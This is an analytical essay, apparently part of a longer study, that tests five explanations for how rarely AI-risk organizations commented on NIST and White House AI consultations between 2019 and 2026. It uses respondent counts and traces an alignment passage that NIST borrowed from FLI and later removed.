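If the hospital's scheduling system counted as high-risk, its developer would have to document that the system minimized the number of names on the waiting list. An inspector reading this might ask what happened to the patients who dropped off the list, but the documentation rule does not require anyone to compare the system's objective with what the patients wanted.

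## Explanations for how often they answered, tested against later consultations

AI-risk organizations sent about 2 percent of the comments on NIST's first call in 2019 and none of the comments on the US research plan the year before. At least five explanations are possible, and each leads to a different prediction about the years after 2020, when the field grew and AI became a subject of everyday debate.

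| Explanation | What should have happened after 2020 if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too few staff, and nobody hired for policy work | Organizations answer more often once they have policy staff |
| A choice to stay out of policy | An organization stays silent until it changes its approach |
| Doubt about what to ask for | Requests become more specific, and more organizations write |
| Officials did not reach out | Organizations answer mainly when someone asks them to |
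| No real shortfall, only a small field | The field's share grows with the number of organizations, while each one answers about as often as before |

### What people in the field said

Staffing is the simplest explanation. GovAI had a core team of seven in 2019, and most of CHAI's researchers were students. Answering a consultation well also takes someone with time to follow an agency from one draft to the next. Anthony Barrett, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, had that time in 2022, and described NIST's new risk framework and related standards as "my main focus" in a forum comment. Cihon, who studied standards at GovAI, came closest to that role in 2019.

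There is less evidence that organizations chose to stay out of policy. MIRI kept most of its research private in 2019. Nate Soares of MIRI advised the White House against broad regulation in 2016, but he did so in response to a public call. Others favored taking part. Cihon urged people to join standards bodies, and the July 2019 forum post about NIST's draft argued for sending safety comments in that round and every later one. When forum users later discussed answering a National Science Foundation request, many were in favor, but some feared it would lead to vague grants that did nothing for safety.

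The 2019 post is better evidence of doubt about what to ask for. Its writer was unsure which comments would have influence and which view of safety would suit a standards body, and so encouraged comments of every kind. The writer expected officials to reply that the subject was important and that they would look into it later, and thought this was the right answer for the time being. Such a comment would have given drafters little reason to change the plan that summer.

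Aryeh Englander put more of the responsibility on officials in 2021. Englander and Wang urged NIST to approach organizations including CHAI, CSET, the AI company Anthropic and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. They also complained in their comment that decision makers often dismiss catastrophic risks as "science fiction" without looking at the arguments. But in 2019, an open call had been enough to get responses from at least CHAI and CSET.

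### NIST's risk framework, 2021–2022

NIST took comments four times while it wrote its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It asked open questions in 2021, then sought comments on a concept paper and two drafts. In 2024 it sought comments on a companion document about generative AI.

The table leaves out the concept paper because it has no comparable list of respondents. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) and *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*.

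| NIST call | Entries | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standards, May–June 2019 | 97 | 2 (2.1%) | 5 (5.2%) |
| Risk framework, open questions, 2021 | 106 | 3 (2.8%) | 5 (4.7%) |
| Risk framework, first draft, 2022 | 90 | 3 (3.3%) | 5 (5.6%) |
| Risk framework, second draft, 2022 | 76 | 1 (1.3%) | 2 (2.6%) |
| Generative AI companion, 2024 | 82 | 10 (12.2%) | 11 (13.4%) |

The strict count includes a filing from the University of California, Berkeley, in every round after 2019. Two of the six signatories of the 2021 filing worked at CHAI, and three, including Barrett, worked at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Counting the later Berkeley filings is a little generous, because it is unclear whether CHAI staff signed them. The other AI-risk respondents in 2021 were FLI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which had not answered either call in 2019. FLI and GovAI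 commented on the first draft.

Only UC Berkeley responded to the second draft, in *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). Berkeley had also commented on the concept paper, so it took part in every round. This fits the staffing explanation well, since it had a researcher who worked mainly on the framework.

Organizations with policy staff did not always respond, though. FLI's contact for its 2021 comments was a senior adviser for government affairs, and GovAI's head of policy co-signed its comments on the first draft. Neither organization is listed as commenting on the second draft. They may have felt they had little to add five months later, or they may have had more pressing work.

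Requests to comment did not always produce a response either. Of the ten organizations that the 2022 forum post urged to comment on the first draft, only GovAI and OpenAI appear on NIST's list under their own names. Most of the ten evidently needed more than a reminder that the call was open, though an invitation from NIST itself might have been more effective than a forum post.

### A passage that NIST borrowed and then dropped

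The comments were more direct than in 2019. In September 2021, Future of Life Institute's *Response to the request for Information* asked the agency to deal with "catastrophic or even existential risks to society". Its two priorities were small or unlikely harms that add up across many uses, and the alignment of increasingly powerful systems. It suggested process standards for the design of a system's incentives and safety requirements for anyone applying for federal AI research funding.

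NIST's concept paper, published that December, contained almost the same passage. Both texts call for "an emphasis on managing the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" and then discuss the need to ensure alignment. NIST removed the word "existential" and wrote of "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks". The match is so long that NIST almost certainly took the passage from FLI. This is stronger evidence of influence than any of the 2019 edits, and the passage concerned alignment.

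Supporters of the passage tried to protect it. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022) called the concept paper an important step in the right direction. CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, by a group of Cambridge researchers, quoted the passage in full and recommended that NIST keep it and add guidance. But NIST left the passage out of the first draft in March 2022, about three months after publishing it.

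In April, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and GovAI both asked for the language on catastrophic risk to be restored. FLI also proposed that testers look for six ways harms can accumulate or combine. One was "accrued risk", in which an event that is unlikely in the short term becomes likely over a longer period. For example, a system with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 26 percent chance of causing at least one in 30 years.

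GovAI's argument was well suited to NIST. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) pointed out that one of NIST's existing guides already rated threats by whether they could have "catastrophic adverse effects". They also asked for a new guiding principle called "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions" or, alternatively, "Specification". They thought organizations would find it easier to align a system with its users' or operators' intentions than with human values in general.

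GovAI and its partners could have made this request in July 2019, but none of their ten edits included it. One reason for the change may be that GovAI later had more to cite, since the four works it used to explain the alignment problem all date from 2020 or 2021. FHI had raised the same ideas with the White House in 2016, but as a request for research, which is easier to write than a principle for a standards agency.

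Doubt about what to ask for therefore helps explain what the organizations wrote, but it explains much less about how often they wrote, because NIST received two AI-risk submissions on its first call in 2019 and three on the first draft in 2022.

The borrowed passage also counts against the idea that officials were the main obstacle. NIST did not have to seek FLI out, and it used FLI's words within three months of receiving them. It is unclear why NIST then removed them. In its 2021 request, NIST had warned that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed for inclusion" in the first version. FLI found this alarming because the test was subjective, and alignment would have been easy to exclude on those grounds.

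### The jump in 2024

Before NIST's next call, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and AI safety had become a subject for heads of government. According to NIST, ten of the 82 entries on the generative AI document came from AI-risk organizations. FLI, GovAI, MIRI and Berkeley were familiar names. The other six had all started after 2020:

- Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior
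- FAR AI, which does technical safety research
- the Center for AI Policy and Control AI, which campaigned for regulation
- Conjecture, a company that works on keeping AI systems under control

Conjecture is a borderline case because it is a business. Without Conjecture and Berkeley, the share would be 8 of 82, or 9.8 percent, still more than four times the share in 2019.

Most of the increase came from the new organizations. Without those six, the list would have had 76 entries, four of them from AI-risk organizations (5.3 percent). The older organizations were no more active than before. Three of the six that existed in 2019 signed or sent a response to NIST's first call that year, and three answered in 2024. Counting the Leverhulme researchers in 2019 and the Berkeley filing in 2024 would raise the count to four in both years.

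The result is similar over a longer period. This table follows the same organizations whose participation rates were compared for 2017–2020:

| Group | 2021 | First draft, 2022 | Second draft, 2022 | 2024 | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry (five organizations) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 18 of 20 (90.0%) |
| AI-risk organizations (six) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 of 24 (25.0%) |
| The same, with Berkeley's filings credited to CHAI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
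| Digital-rights groups (four) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 16 (18.8%) |

Before 2021, the six AI-risk organizations had answered 28 percent of the calls with complete lists, so their rate hardly changed unless CHAI is credited with every Berkeley filing. EPIC submitted all three answers from the digital-rights groups. Other digital-rights groups also wrote to NIST, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the second draft, so the low figure for these four organizations doesn't represent the whole movement.

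This is what the small-field explanation predicts, but staff and public attention may still have mattered. The new organizations needed money and people to exist, and public attention probably helped them get both. The subject was also closer to their interests, since the later document covered generative AI, the kind of system that Apollo Research and METR test, while the 2019 call was about federal participation in standards.

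MIRI is the only older organization that clearly changed its behavior. It is missing from every NIST list between 2019 and 2022, then appears in 2024, the year it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its earlier absence looks more like a deliberate choice than the result of a staff shortage, since its research team was already more than twice the size of GovAI's in 2019.

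Newer policy groups also choose consultations by subject. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, has published replies to the Commerce Department on reporting rules for advanced models, to NIST on the misuse of such models, and to the Defense Department. It is not on the 2024 list for the generative AI document.

Some responses are hard to attribute to an organization. GovAI's *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order* says it gives its authors' views, not GovAI's. An organization with more policy researchers may produce more of these personal responses, which a count by organization would miss.

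### The AI Action Plan, 2025

In February 2025, the White House asked the public what to include in a national AI Action Plan. It published 10,068 responses that April, more than 100 times as many as NIST had received for its first call in 2019. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the full set.

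The model sorted respondents into three groups and discarded comments that were off-topic or too vague:

| Group | Comments | Share of 10,068 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 | 0.2% |
| Small tech, including venture capital | 249 | 2.5% |
| Civil society, including individuals | 9,318 | 92.6% |
| Discarded | 485 | 4.8% |

It also gave most of the remaining comments two labels from a list of six "worldviews", such as "Accelerationist" or "Public Interest AI". In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99 percent of the groups and 85 percent of the worldviews. The two models could agree and both be wrong, though the researchers corrected some mistakes by hand.

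The study gives no figure for AI-risk organizations. Its civil-society group includes private citizens, universities, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo. The closest worldview is "Safety Advocate", for people concerned with long-term and catastrophic risks. The instructions to the model listed "AI alignment" as a typical phrase. Carvão and colleagues describe these advocates as a small, closely connected coalition, but their two main examples are Anthropic and Intel. Only one of the 45 responses they read closely, from the Center for AI Policy, came from an organization in the strict count.

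The labels may also understate concern about safety. Carvão and colleagues told the model to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it presented American leadership in AI as a matter of international competition. Anthropic asked for mandatory tests of models that could threaten national security, and the study places it in both camps. An AI-risk organization writing to an administration that cared about American leadership had good reason to use similar language. If it also discussed openness or fairness, it could have received two labels other than the safety one and been left out of the safety group.

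The call drew so many responses that fifty AI-risk organizations would have made up only 0.5 percent of the total. About 1,230 of them would have had to respond to match their 12.2 percent share of the 2024 list.

More public attention also did not necessarily mean more attention to alignment. The model could not find a second worldview for 463 of the civil-society comments, many of which called the use of creative work to train AI a form of theft. Others objected to job losses or environmental damage. Drafters would have needed a way to find the few comments about an AI system's goals among thousands on other subjects. The think tank IFP (2025) used AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 submissions and put them in a searchable database, which makes the search much easier for an official who already knows what to look for.

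### Consultations in 2026 and rivalry within civil society

The newest calls are harder to use as tests because their respondents have not been sorted in the same way. *RFIs & public comments*, an unofficial list of federal calls, gives 9 March 2026 as the closing date for a Commerce Department request on AI security. This is probably the call on AI agents whose total is uncertain, and the number of AI-risk organizations that answered it is also unclear.

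The same list includes a health department call on using AI in early clinical trials. Few people would fault MIRI for ignoring that call. As agencies ask about AI in more fields, participation rates will depend heavily on which calls count as relevant.

Measuring what respondents wanted is similarly difficult in Canada's recent AI consultation. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* searched the entries for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent and about harms in 34.6 percent. The harms figure could include both respondents worried about losing a job and respondents worried about losing control of AI, so it cannot show whether interest in alignment had grown.

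AI-risk organizations may also have competed with other civil-society groups over which harms mattered. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner, 2026), a conference paper from the University of Amsterdam, compares the arguments of two organizations that were very active during the making of the EU's AI Act. One represents traditional digital-rights groups, which put fundamental rights first, and the other represents newer, US-based, AI-focused groups, which mostly want to reduce existential and systemic risks. Fenner argues that civil society has so little influence over EU law that one of these ideas of risk is likely to win at the other's expense.

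The paper is evidence that by then at least one organization of the second kind was not avoiding policy. It is weaker evidence of a general conflict, because Fenner chose the two organizations to illustrate a division, and two cases cannot show how many groups were on each side. Some respondents raised concerns from both sides. The Berkeley researchers told NIST in 2021 that threats to democracy, human rights and global safety could make each other worse, and asked it to address all three. The AI Act also contains something from both sides, since it bans some uses outright and mentions alignment in a recital.

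Competition of this kind could affect what drafters do with comments, but it poorly explains why organizations did not respond. NIST did not limit the number of responses, so EPIC's 2024 comment did not displace anyone else's. If anything, an organization that feared losing the argument had more reason to respond.

### Which explanations survive

The small size of the field explains most of the low shares, but it explains less well why none of the six organizations answered the US research plan of 2018. Their absence from the 46 comments is not surprising by itself, since it would happen about 39 percent of the time if AI-risk organizations typically sent 2 percent of comments. But the six answered 42 percent of NIST's calls in 2019. If each had also had a 42 percent chance of answering the research plan, and had decided independently, the chance of none answering would have been about 4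 percent.

The organizations shared staff and knew each other's plans, so their decisions were not independent, and the true chance was probably higher. Lack of time is still plausibly part of the explanation. The call on the research plan stayed open for a month. NIST's first call in 2019 was originally meant to do the same, but it was extended. People often write to meet whatever deadline they have, but without the extension NIST might have received fewer AI-risk comments, or none.

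Staffing therefore remains a viable explanation for which organizations answered and when, and Berkeley is the best example. It is plausible that MIRI deliberately stayed out of policy between 2019 and 2022, but not that FLI or GovAI did, because they kept writing. Doubt about what to ask for does more to explain why requests on alignment were missing than why letters were.

Blaming officials is the weakest of the five explanations for how often organizations responded, because the consultations were open to everyone and NIST used what FLI sent. Englander's complaint about dismissive decision makers may still have been fair, but it would apply to how they treated the submissions they received, including NIST's decision to drop the passage on alignment.
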